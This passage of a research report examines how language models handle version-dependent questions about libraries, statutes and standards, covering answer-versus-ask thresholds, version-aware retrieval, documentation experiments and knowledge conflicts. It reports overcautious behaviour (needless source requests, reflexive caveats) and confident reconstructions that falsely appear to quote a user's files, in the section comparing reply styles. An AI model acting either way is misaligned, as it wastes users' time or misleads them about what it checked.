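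The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of space, it answered "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. It could often also explain what was wrong with the problem, but the researchers had asked why the problem was unanswerable, which revealed that it was. Probes are less affected by such hints. By the end of the reasoning, they distinguished answerable problems from unanswerable ones with over 80 per cent accuracy for most of the models.

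Using such a probe to detect doubt and prompt the model to abstain raised abstention to between 61 and 78 per cent, and lowered accuracy on solvable problems by at most 2.5 points. It is uncertain how far this applies to versioned artifacts. A model can discover that a maths problem is missing a number by trying to solve it, but the tenant's question seems complete, and a model that remembers the old rule can work through it without getting stuck.

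### Recognising the type of question

Instead of measuring confidence, a model can look at what kind of question it has received. It can judge whether two versions of the text could give different answers without knowing which answer is right. Four types of question should make it cautious:

- *An exact value*, such as a default setting, a deadline, a threshold or the name of an argument.
- *A named version*, such as PyTorch 2.5 or the 2024 edition of a medical guideline.
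- *A dated fact*, where the answer depends on when something happened, as with the tenant's email or the blood sample.
- *A private file*, such as "our" server configuration or "my" lease.

Checking whether an answer depends on a particular version or file can catch errors that confidence signals miss. A model can be fully confident that `weights_only` is off by default and still recognise that defaults change between releases. It can also recognise that a company's upload limit depends on a file it hasn't been given, even if its general answers about nginx are accurate.

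The evidence that models can do this is encouraging but indirect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain made both reasoning models and other models abstain more, without adding many inappropriate abstentions. Huang and colleagues found that reminding models to consider the timing of events helped them choose the older Chinese statutes. Neither experiment measured how accurately a model can sort questions into the four types above.

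A model can't always tell a question's type from its wording. A tenant who writes "My landlord has rejected my objection, can he do that?" mentions no date, version or exact value, although the answer depends on one word of a statute. Answers to broad questions can also go out of date, as with the question about the repealed law on coal subsidies. When an agent writes code, the exact values appear in its own output, so it would have to check what it is writing as well as what the user asked.

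The larger problem is needless requests. If GPT-5.4 asked for documentation every time a question named a release, roughly nine out of ten requests would be unnecessary, judging by its scores in *LibEvoBench*.

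## Choosing between answering, looking up and asking

A model has to weigh the trouble of consulting the source against the harm a wrong answer would do. Asking for the source may be justified even if nine requests out of ten are needless, provided the tenth prevents a serious mistake.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the user and an error costs *L*. From memory, the model answers correctly with probability *p*. Consulting the source costs *k*, which covers the time a search takes or the effort a user spends finding a document. The model is then right with probability *q*, which falls short of 1 because the model can still misread the text. The expected values are:

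- *Answering from memory:* p − (1 − p)L, which equals p(1 + L) − L
- *Consulting the source:* q − (1 − q)L − k, which equals q(1 + L) − L − k

Memory is the better choice when the first value is higher. The two −L terms cancel, and dividing by 1 + L leaves:

p > q − k/(1 + L)

The user is 1 + L worse off with an error than with a correct answer, so the last term is the burden of consulting the source as a fraction of that difference. As errors become more harmful, the fraction shrinks and the model has to be surer of its memory before relying on it.

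### Errors that nobody notices

The harm an error does depends heavily on whether someone catches it. In an illustrative scoring scheme, a correct answer is worth 1 point. Consulting the source subtracts 0.5 points and makes the model right 97 per cent of the time. An error subtracts 0.2 points if the user catches it at once and 10 if the user misses it.

| | Users catch 95% of errors | Users catch 10% of errors |
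|---|---|---|
| Average cost of an error (L) | 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.69 | 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 10 = 9.02 |
| Answer from memory only if p exceeds | 0.97 − 0.5/1.69 ≈ 0.67 | 0.97 − 0.5/10.02 ≈ 0.92 |

A model that is wrong on one question in five should answer from memory if users catch nearly all its mistakes, but a model that is wrong on one in ten should consult the source if users miss nearly all of them. The case for consulting the source therefore depends more on how hard errors are to notice than on how rare the artifact is or how often the model gets it wrong. A call to a function that no longer exists is close to the case in the left-hand column, because the program crashes and the user sees the mistake. The tenant's question and code that runs despite being written for the wrong release belong in the right-hand column, where users miss most errors.

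Whether nine needless requests in ten are too many depends on how often users catch errors. With the same numbers, ten requests place a total burden of 5 on the user and cut the expected number of errors from 1 to 0.3. If users catch most errors, preventing 0.7 of an error is worth about 1.2, so the requests waste the user's time. If users miss most errors, it is worth about 7, so the requests are worthwhile.

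There is a little evidence that people can do worse than a catch rate of 10 per cent. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 21 people checked an assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a hotel. Only one identified a factual error that contradicted the supporting source, and six identified a recommendation that broke one of their stated requirements. The sample is tiny and nobody was making a real purchase, but an answer based on last year's statute is the kind of error that only one person caught, since it contradicts a text the user would have to open.

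The thresholds also depend on the penalty for consulting a source. A penalty of 0.5 might represent a user hunting for a document. If the penalty for a search is only 0.05, the thresholds rise to about 0.94 and 0.97, so a model with a quick and reliable search tool should use it for almost any version-dependent question. A search isn't worth even a small penalty if it produces no more correct outcomes than memory, as with ChatGPT-5.2's searches on the German pre-amendment questions.

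Sometimes neither option is good enough. If saying "I don't know" is worth 0, answering after consulting the source is better in the right-hand case only if the model is then right more than 95 per cent of the time. In the German tests, the best outcome score with the correct version of the law retrieved was 87 per cent. On these numbers, the model should find the text, show it to the tenant and leave the conclusion to a tenants' association or a lawyer.

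Such a rule is easy to misapply because a model's confidence is a poor estimate of *p* for version errors. It also rules out using one confidence threshold for every question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise fixed thresholds because developers have to retune them for each task. Their agents instead estimate how much a question would improve the expected result and subtract the effort it demands of the user. Across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives and gained up to 1.36 points of utility where asking demanded a lot of effort.

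*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies a choice closer to the one here, between answering a factual question from memory and retrieving evidence first. A correct answer scores 1 without retrieval and a discounted amount, γ, with it. If p is the probability of answering correctly from memory and q is the probability after retrieval, the model should answer at once when p is greater than γq. A wrong answer scores 0 whatever its consequences, so the threshold is the same for a trivia question as for a question about someone's tenancy. This scoring is reasonable for studying whether retrieval is worth the extra work, but it leaves out the harm a wrong answer can do, which is the reason for caution about statutes.

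### What to fetch and what to ask for

A model should look up the sources it can access and ask the user for information that only the user has. A coding agent that needs to know the PyTorch release should open `requirements.txt` or check the installed package instead of asking the developer. The wording of section 574b is public, so a model with web access should look it up. Neither model can look up the day the tenant sent his email, or read cooperative articles that exist only in members' filing cabinets.

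Many questions require the model both to ask the user and to look something up, and the order matters. If a tenant asks about the law, the model needs the relevant date before it can search for the right version. When helping a developer, it can read the project files first, since they may already contain everything it would have asked for.

Often the model doesn't know whether the information is within reach. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this with an agent handling a purchase whose specification may or may not appear in records of earlier orders. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Let *r* be the probability that they do, and *s* the probability that one search finds it if so. After *n* failures, the next search succeeds with probability

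rs(1 − s)ⁿ / (1 − r + r(1 − s)ⁿ)

If r is 0.6 and s is 0.7, the first search has a 42 per cent chance of success. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to 22 per cent after one failure and 8 per cent after two. Further searching mostly delays a question the agent will have to ask anyway.

Wang and colleagues weigh the burden of interrupting someone separately from the burden of answering, and also account for the burdens of searching and delay. This makes it sensible to ask before the search is over. The agent can post its question, keep looking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, so that the user has only been disturbed by the notification. An agent with plenty of other work may also have reason to ask sooner, because the user can reply while it gets on with the rest. A coding agent unsure which release the production server runs could ask at the start, then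 write the parts that don't depend on the answer while it waits.

The model assumes that a successful search always returns the right answer and that the agent can recognise it. That assumption often fails for versioned artifacts. An agent may find a `requirements.txt` that nobody has updated since the last migration, stop looking and never ask. The agent should accept a search result as the answer only if the result also shows which version it belongs to.

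Sometimes the information a model needs was never written down. Wang and colleagues show two coding agents that have stopped to question the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The answers may be in the issue history or the tests, but if nobody has written them down, asking for a source won't help and the agent has to ask the person to decide.

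### What a good request contains

When a model asks for a source, it should request the smallest piece of text that would settle the question and explain which detail depends on it. It should also tell the user whatever is true in every version, so that the reply is useful even before the user provides the source. If it would help, the model can add a provisional answer, clearly labelled as one.

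The table compares such a request with three common alternatives for two questions. In one, an employee asks whether people can still log in to the company's server with a password. In the other, a German tenant asks whether he can object to his landlord's notice by email, and the model has no search tool.

| Reply | Password logins | Objecting by email |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | I can't see your server, so I can't answer that. | I can't confirm what the law currently requires. |
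| Generic disclaimer | No, password logins are off. Setups vary, so check with your administrator. | No, you need a signed letter. Laws change, so consult a lawyer. |
| Confident reconstruction | No. Your `sshd_config` contains the line `PasswordAuthentication no`. | No. Section 574b requires you to object "in writing", so an email is invalid. |
| Source request | OpenSSH allows password logins unless someone has turned them off. Please run `sudo sshd -T` and paste the lines for `passwordauthentication` and `kbdinteractiveauthentication`. Until you've checked, assume that passwords still work. | You can object on grounds of hardship, normally at least two months before the tenancy ends. Whether an email is enough depends on section 574b(1), first sentence, as in force on the day you object. Please paste that sentence. Until then, a signed letter is the safe choice. |

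The bare refusals are honest, but the employee and the tenant still don't know what to look for. The disclaimers are worse than they appear, because they follow answers that may be wrong without indicating which part to doubt. Models also attach the same disclaimer to sound answers, so readers learn to skip it. The reconstructions are the most dangerous. They look as if the model has consulted the source, so the employee has no reason to check them.

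Asking for a small text has practical advantages. Two lines of server output take seconds to paste and contain no passwords or keys, whereas the whole configuration might expose details the company would rather keep private. Like `nginx -T`, the command also covers any included files. (It can miss exceptions for particular users, which administrators define in separate blocks, so the model should ask about those if they matter.)

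Both provisional answers err on the safe side. If the company assumes that passwords still work, it only has to check, while assuming that they don't could leave the server open to password guessing. A signed letter satisfies both the old rule and the new one. A provisional answer does harm when the user might act on it irreversibly, as when a tenant hears that his email was "probably" invalid and starts moving out.

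The tenant's case also shows that an uncertain detail isn't always worth asking about. The model's uncertainty about the statute is the same in February and April, but asking for its text is optional in February, while the tenant can still post a signed letter, and essential in April, after the deadline.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests AI agents on this distinction with Ask2Decide, a benchmark in which an agent helps someone make a decision and only that person knows some of the relevant facts. Each decision is written as an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate how much worse the final plan could be if a given fact stayed hidden, without relying on anyone's opinion of which questions were good. The benchmark also has matched controls in which the hidden fact doesn't change the best plan, so it can penalise an agent that asks about everything.

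If a model can answer correctly for both versions, it may not need to ask which one the user has. When a developer asks for the default for `weights_only`, the model can say that it is off up to PyTorch 2.5 and on from 2.6. This adds half a sentence to the answer and avoids a follow-up question. It works only if the model can recall which version introduced the change, so it suits well-known changes better than obscure ones.

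### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current edition, dated 29 October 2026, organises its guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

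The guidance on clarifying questions leaves much to judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new Model Spec with the previous edition in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. In his summary, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible meanings if it can, and should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That passage is about people's wishes, not their software, but a model that assumes a release without telling the developer makes a similar, smaller mistake.

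Earlier editions were more specific. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists guidelines in the February 2025 edition on stating assumptions, asking clarifying questions when appropriate and expressing uncertainty. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) wanted models to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask accordingly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 update clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The Model Spec is itself versioned, with at least six editions since the start of 2025, so a model that answers from memory about what OpenAI expects of it could easily quote guidance that no longer applies.

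Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January 2026. Under it, Claude should be calibrated, which includes admitting uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should also volunteer information that the user would probably want. A model following both principles would tell the tenant that the form requirement may have changed, even if he asked only about hardship.

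The constitution warns just as firmly against needless caution. Askell and colleagues treat unhelpfulness as a real drawback and list unnecessary caveats among the familiar failings of an overcautious model. Waiting for a person during a long autonomous task can waste a lot of time, so they want Claude to look for alternatives, such as posing a question while it continues to work or making choices that are easy to reverse. They think a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Wang and colleagues derive a similar result mathematically.

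Neither company publishes a threshold for when a model should answer rather than ask, and either document could be read to support either choice for a model that is right nine times in ten. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Models also don't always follow the written guidance. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models did not yet fully meet the new edition of the Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

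### The burden on users

When a model asks for the source, the user has to find it before getting an answer. If the model would usually have been right from memory, most of these requests waste the user's time. Users may then ignore them or switch to a product that answers straight away, in which case asking doesn't protect them from wrong answers.

Developers have commercial reasons to take this seriously. OpenAI wrote in its March 2026 release notes that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, made in response to user feedback, reduced unnecessary dead ends and caveats. Two days later the company promoted GPT-5.4 as needing "less back and forth". People who supervise several agents also have to divide their attention among the agents' questions. Wang and colleagues cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees built tools to triage their agents' requests.

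The experimental evidence is more favourable to asking questions than this suggests. After their pilot, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Half of them first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. This group rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10 and generally disagreed that answering took much extra effort (a mean of 2.8 on a seven-point scale). They were also more satisfied with the assistant than the people who got no questions (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7).

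These questions were far easier to answer than a request for a source, though. Choosing between two options takes seconds, but finding a lease or getting an administrator to run a command may take an hour. The researchers had also screened the questions for relevance. They cite earlier work in which good questions helped people search for information and poor ones hindered them. So the experiment shows that people don't mind a few relevant questions, but not how they would react to a request for a document.

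A model can remove much of the burden on the user by searching first and asking only when the answer would change what the user should do. A good request starts with what is true in every version, so the user gets something useful before doing any work. A model with memory of past conversations could ask for the PyTorch release once and reuse the answer, but it should recheck the project's files before each reuse because developers upgrade.

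Zheng and colleagues found a less obvious drawback to asking. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the assistant's response, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not, and were more likely to accept it unchanged. This helped when the response was correct, but they also accepted 52 per cent of the responses in which the researchers had planted an error, compared with 39 per cent in the other group.

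Errors were hardest to spot in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, the buyer needed a smart lock fitted within a week, and the assistant asked whether they would rather install it themselves or hire someone. A faulty response respected that choice but recommended a lock with a two-week delivery time. Among people who had answered questions, 60 per cent accepted a response with an error in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43 per cent when the error was elsewhere. The study design can't show whether answering questions reassured them or whether they preferred the response because it matched their choices.

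A tenant who has pasted in section 574b may likewise relax and assume that the model has applied it correctly. Asking can therefore lower the share of errors that users catch. If that share falls from 95 to 50 per cent in the first worked case, the average loss from each error the model still makes with the source rises from 0.69 to 5.1, and the threshold for answering from memory drops from about 0.67 to 0.60. The effect is modest only because the example assumes that the model is right 97 per cent of the time once it has the source.

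Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants could show which requirements they have checked and run extra checks on the parts they asked about. When a model has asked for a source, the simplest way to show its check is to quote the decisive words beside the conclusion. If the model tells the tenant that his email was valid, it should put "in Textform" next to that claim so he can compare it with the sentence he pasted.

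## Getting the right version of the source

A model that consults the source still has to work out which version applies, fetch the text of that version, and check that it was in force or installed at the relevant time. A mistake in any of these steps is hard to notice afterwards because the answer still accurately quotes a real document.

### Establishing the version

A software project records the releases of the libraries it uses in several places, and these can disagree. In a JavaScript project, `package.json` lists the releases the developer will accept, often as a range such as `^16.1.0`, which means 16.1.0 or later but below 17. The lock file records the exact release the installer chose from that range, and the `node_modules` folder holds the code itself. If a colleague upgrades a library and the developer copies the new lock file without reinstalling, the lock file lists a release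 that isn't on the developer's machine. An agent should use the installed package to explain an error on that machine, but it needs the release running on the server to explain an error on the live website.

In a repository that holds several applications, each application may have its own copy of a library. The documentation of Next.js, a framework for building websites, warns that the Next.js package may not be visible from the top folder of such a repository. An agent that looks only there may find nothing and rely on memory instead.

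In law, the date of the decisive event usually determines which version applies. For the German tenant, that is the day he sent his email, not the day he signed the lease. Huang and colleagues note that a newer provision may still apply to earlier events, for example to fill a gap in the old law or to protect someone's rights better.

Amendments have several dates. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) distinguishes the date an official system records a rule from the date the rule takes effect. The tenancy amendment appeared in the gazette about two months before it took effect, so a system that filtered by publication date would wrongly accept an email sent in November 2024.

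Sometimes a user needs to specify both the date the law applies to and the date from which it is viewed. Suppose a parliament passes a tax change in June, backdated to January. A court hearing a case in July needs the new text, but someone reviewing an adviser's work from March needs the law as it stood in March. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) proposes a lookup function that takes the two dates separately, so it can return either text.

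### Searching among near-identical versions

Most retrieval systems turn each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Successive versions of a statute have almost the same embedding. Article 219 of the French tax code sets the standard rate of corporate income tax, which was 33⅓ per cent in 2018, 31 in 2019, 28 in 2020, 26.5 in 2021 and 25 from 2022. A search for the 2018 rate matches all five versions about equally well.

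*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) collected 32,436 dated versions of French tax provisions and tested eleven models on 209 questions about past law. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both the right article and the right value. The models averaged 3.0 per cent from memory and 2.7 per cent when they could search the current code. They averaged 98.3 per cent with an index of all versions and a search that took account of the date.

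The two low figures are a poor guide to ordinary questions, because the researchers had discarded every question that any of the models could answer from memory, and for all but one of the rest, the current text didn't contain the right value. The high figure is more informative, but about five-sixths of the questions named the article, which made the search easier. A tenant who has never heard of section 574b wouldn't name it, so a retrieval system would have a harder time finding it.

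*NitiBench+* (2026) measured the effect on a broader range of questions, all about Thai law. It compared answers based on the text in force at the time with answers based on the current text, using a score that combines the verdict with the reasoning. Scores barely differed where the law hadn't changed. Using the historical text raised them by 0.25 points for amended laws and by 0.79 for repealed ones.

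Most of that gain came from better reasoning. Agreement with the court's decision rose by only 1.6 percentage points on amended law and 4.5 on repealed law. The effects are far smaller than in the French study partly because some of the Thai amendments changed only the wording of a provision. When models had to find the historical text themselves, the gains shrank to 0.11 and 0.47 points.

Technical documentation causes the same confusion. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) asked about the stability of a function called `assert.CallTracker` in release 15.14.0 of the JavaScript runtime Node.js. An ordinary search returned pages from three releases, including a later one that marks the function as deprecated. Their system labels each document with its version when indexing it and links successive versions. A language model then extracts the version mentioned in a question,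 and the system searches only the matching documents.

With DeepSeek-R1 70B, this system answered 90 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 58 for ordinary retrieval. On the 20 questions that asked for content from a particular version, it scored 100 per cent and ordinary retrieval scored 55. It also answered six of ten questions about changes that no changelog mentioned, by comparing the versions directly. The team that built the system also wrote the questions. The advantage was much smaller with a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, which scored 55 per cent with the system and 47 without it.

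*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a system already in use that has a separate field to record whether a document has been superseded. The operators can update this field and use it as a filter. The paper rejects the simpler remedy of adding a line such as "superseded by the 2025 edition" to the text of each old document, because the operators often learn that a document has a successor only after they have indexed it without the warning. The system starts writing an answer only if the documents that pass the filter meet the question's requirements for version and scope. If none do, that would be a good time to ask the user for the missing text.

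An agent can also use two tools, as in *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), where it searches the web for general legal background and takes the exact wording from a database of dated statutes. Asked which will prevails when both spouses died in 2004, the agent retrieved the Inheritance Law that applied before China's Civil Code. Using a database for the wording makes sense because web search was unreliable on older facts in the German benchmark. In *DeclineCraft*, repeated searches made models less willing to admit that the answer was missing, so more searching is not a substitute for the right database.

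### Documentation that agents left unopened

A document for the right version doesn't help if the agent never opens it. In early 2026 Vercel, the company that maintains Next.js, tested ways of giving coding agents the documentation for Next.js 16, which had features missing from the models' training data. Vercel reported the results in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*.

One method was an optional package called a *skill*. The agent sees a skill's name and a short description, and must decide whether to open the rest. The other method used `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions that coding agents load at the start of a session. Vercel added to this file an index of where to find each documentation page and an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the model remembered. The table shows the percentage of tasks that passed.

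| Setup | Build | Style checks | Tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84 | 95 | 63 | 53 |
| Optional package | 84 | 89 | 58 | 53 |
| Optional package, with an instruction to open it | 95 | 100 | 84 | 79 |
| Index always in context | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In 56 per cent of cases, agents never opened the optional package. Claude Sonnet 4.6 likewise never used its web search in *LibEvoBench*. The agents may have had no reason to doubt what they remembered. For example, Next.js used to let code read a visitor's cookies immediately, but current releases require it to wait for them. A model that remembers the old call already has a way to read a cookie, so it has no obvious reason to check the documentation.

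Vercel says the index succeeded mainly because it removed this decision. That probably explains much of the rise from 53 to 79 per cent, which was achieved just by telling agents to open the package. It can't explain the rest of the index's gain, because agents given that instruction opened the package more than 95 per cent of the time and still failed a fifth of the tasks.

The order of work seems to have mattered too. When the instruction required agents to open the package first, they followed the documentation closely and overlooked the project. In one task they wrote the page correctly but left out a necessary change to the configuration file. They did better when told to explore the project before reading the documentation. The index may also have helped by listing features that the model had never heard of and so wouldn't have searched for.

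Vercel has an interest in showing that agents work well with its framework, and its test suite is small. Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but all the percentages fit a total of 19. If that is the total, the index beat the instructed package by four tasks. The index also came with its own instruction to trust the documentation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the index in context.

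### What permanent context costs

Vercel compressed the first version of the index from about 40 kilobytes to 8 without lowering the pass rate. The compressed index is roughly 2,000 tokens or more, which stay in the model's context on every turn. That is a small amount for one framework, but a project with 50 libraries would need 400 kilobytes of indexes at the same rate, most of it irrelevant to any given task, and long contexts have problems of their own. *@skills* (2026) points out that the descriptions of optional packages also occupy the prompt permanently, and puts the number of packages an agent can reliably choose among at well under a hundred.

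Since release 16.2, the Next.js package has included its own documentation, so the pages match the installed release. Projects on 16.1 or earlier need a separate command to download the matching pages. From release 16.3, the development server also writes a notice into `AGENTS.md` when it detects a coding agent. The notice, headed "This is NOT the Next.js you know", warns that interfaces, conventions and file structure may differ from the model's training data, and tells the agent to read the relevant guide before writing code.

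The main advantage of the notice is that it doesn't rely on the model to judge its own memory, since models are poor at detecting version errors. It also sends models to the documentation when they already know the release well, but these unnecessary lookups do little harm when the documentation is a local file that is quick to read.

Some of the newest agents may no longer need the help. Next.js publishes results by model, and five of the 16 current agents in early November 2026 passed every task without the bundled documentation. Ten of the other 11 did better with it. A selection:

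| Model | Without documentation (%) | With documentation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93 | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 86 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 75 | 93 |

These scores are generous because a task counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. The second column reflects additional tasks passed with the documentation, so it may hide tasks on which the documentation made the models do worse. The newest models have probably trained on code for Next.js 16, so their perfect scores don't show that they could handle the next release from memory.

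### Tests by others

The independent evidence on project context is much less favourable. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 real programming tasks from projects whose developers had written a context file for agents. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 per cent, which could easily be chance, and agents did slightly worse with files written by a language model than with no file. Both kinds made runs more expensive, by more than 20 per cent on average for the generated files. Agents followed the instructions in the files, but the general project overviews didn't help them.

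Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared no context, a file always in context, and a set of pages that agents could open as needed. Claude Code passed 53, 56 and 56 per cent of its runs in these conditions, and Codex passed 59, 57 and 53 per cent. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could have missed even a large effect. Khatri's inspection of near misses is more useful, because it showed that the agents had usually failed through a bug or a poor design, which no fact about the project would have fixed.

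Neither study tested documentation for an unfamiliar release, so they don't contradict Vercel. They suggest that extra text helps when the obstacle is a missing fact. Results from *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), a benchmark for Rails, another web framework, are consistent with this. With the framework's guides and interface documentation, GPT-5.6 Luna used Rails' built-in functions more often and wrote fewer replacements of its own, but its success rate barely changed.

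*test: add adoption skill evals*, a note on a code change by Next.js's own developers, compares ways of helping Claude Opus 4.8 move a project to a newer feature. On one migration, the agent met three of six criteria both with and without the bundled documentation, and all six with a skill that set out the procedure. Each setup was run only once, so the result is only a hint that documentation alone is not always enough. On another migration, the agent without documentation sensibly read the code of the installed package and worked out the change from that.

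Optional packages can also work well. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, tested one that points agents to the current documentation for Google's Gemini models. Across 117 prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 28.2 to 96.6 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. Google was also testing its own product. The test was narrower than Vercel's, because a response failed only if it used one of Google's old programming libraries. The agent had two tools, one for opening the package and one for fetching web pages, so it had few ways to overlook the package.

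How often agents open such packages seems to depend heavily on the model. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), GPT-5.5 opened at least one in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in the same program with the same packages, opened none. Stronger models may close part of the gap that Vercel found. But an agent is more likely to miss a package when a task needs several. In *Skill Roulette* (2026), Lee, Lulla and colleagues calculate that an agent with a 60 per cent chance of opening each of four relevant packages would open all four only 13 per cent of the time, if the decisions were independent.

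A package that someone copied into a project last year can itself be out of date. Schmid and McDonald warn that users have to update skills by hand, and that an old one could do more harm than good. Documentation that ships inside the library avoids this problem.

### Checking that the text applies

An agent can inspect installed software directly. In Python, it can print the library's version and call `help(torch.load)` to see the function's arguments and defaults in the release that will run the code. Finding the right version of a law or technical standard usually requires a record of which text replaced which, and those records have gaps, such as when the German government's statute website is updated late.

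In November 2026, Shah and colleagues tested whether a second model would notice such a gap when checking an answer. They used 48 cases in which one internet technical standard replaced another, because the publisher of these standards keeps an exact record of replacements. For example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the standard for sending email. Each checking model saw an answer that cited the old document, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers removed any sentence that stated the replacement, so the model had to infer it.

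When the judges also had a correct record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 citations to those documents each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Record lists the old document as "in force" | Record has "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
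|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, usually accepting the outdated citation without comment. Gemini and Claude both recognised from the documents that RFC 2821 had a successor, but missed this when the record listed RFC 2821 as in force. The wording "no replacement recorded" was strictly true but helped very little.

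After being warned about the gaps, three of the judges again caught most of the errors they had started missing, but the warning also brought back false alarms. Some test answers correctly cited an older standard that a newer one had updated without replacing. When Gemini and GPT-5.5 trusted the record, they wrongly objected to none of these 48 answers. With the warning, Gemini objected to six and GPT-5.5 to eight. They seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing the two against each other.

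The results come from four models and one collection of standards, which is unusually tidy because a new standard often repeats its predecessor's title and much of its abstract. On the 15 replacements with a different title, GPT-5.5 still caught 13 from the documents alone, but Claude caught seven and Gemma two. Contracts could be even harder. A two-page amendment may look nothing like the lease it changes, and if a tenant pastes in only the lease, the model can't see that the amendment exists. It would have to ask whether the parties have changed anything since they signed.

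## What models do when a source contradicts their memory

A model can have the right text in its context and still answer from memory. Suppose the tenant pastes in section 574b as it stood in February 2025, but the model has read hundreds of commentaries on the older wording. The pasted sentence lets him object by email, and the remembered one doesn't. Researchers call such a disagreement a *knowledge conflict*. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, follow an earlier survey in distinguishing three kinds:

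- *Context-memory conflict.* The supplied text contradicts what the model remembers, as in the tenant's case.
- *Inter-context conflict.* Two supplied texts contradict each other. A search for section 574b might return both the amended section and a tenants' guide from 2023.
- *Intra-memory conflict.* The model's memory holds both answers, so it may give one or the other depending on how the user words the question. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, traces this to contradictory accounts of a fact in the training data, which any much-discussed statute will leave behind once it changes.

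### The standard experiment

Most research concerns the first kind and follows the same steps. Researchers ask a model a question without any text and record its answer. They then supply a text that supports a different answer, ask again, and count how often the model changes its mind. The usual summary is the *memorization ratio*:

M = p₀ / (p₀ + pₛ)

Here p₀ is the share of questions on which the model repeats its original answer, and pₛ is the share on which it adopts the answer in the text. If a model repeats its original answer on 20 of 100 questions, adopts the text's answer on 50 and does neither on 30, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 0.29.

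The calculation leaves out the 30 other answers, even though most of them are probably wrong. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can mean either that the model set its knowledge aside or that it never knew the answer.

### Stubborn or receptive

The two best-known studies seem to disagree. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5 models, which predate ChatGPT, to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. After they changed one passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the country fought in the First World War.

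The results cover only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. Models trained on a standard set of general questions rarely gave the altered passage's answer more than half the time, and they repeated the original answer in up to 20 per cent of cases. Models trained on questions about news articles repeated it in up to 75 per cent. Many of the remaining answers matched neither version.

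Larger models were more likely to answer from memory when a passage contradicted it. On questions from the training set, the memorization ratio rose from under 15 per cent to at least 50 per cent as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Training on poorly matched passages also made models more likely to ignore passages later, presumably because they had learned that the passages often didn't help.

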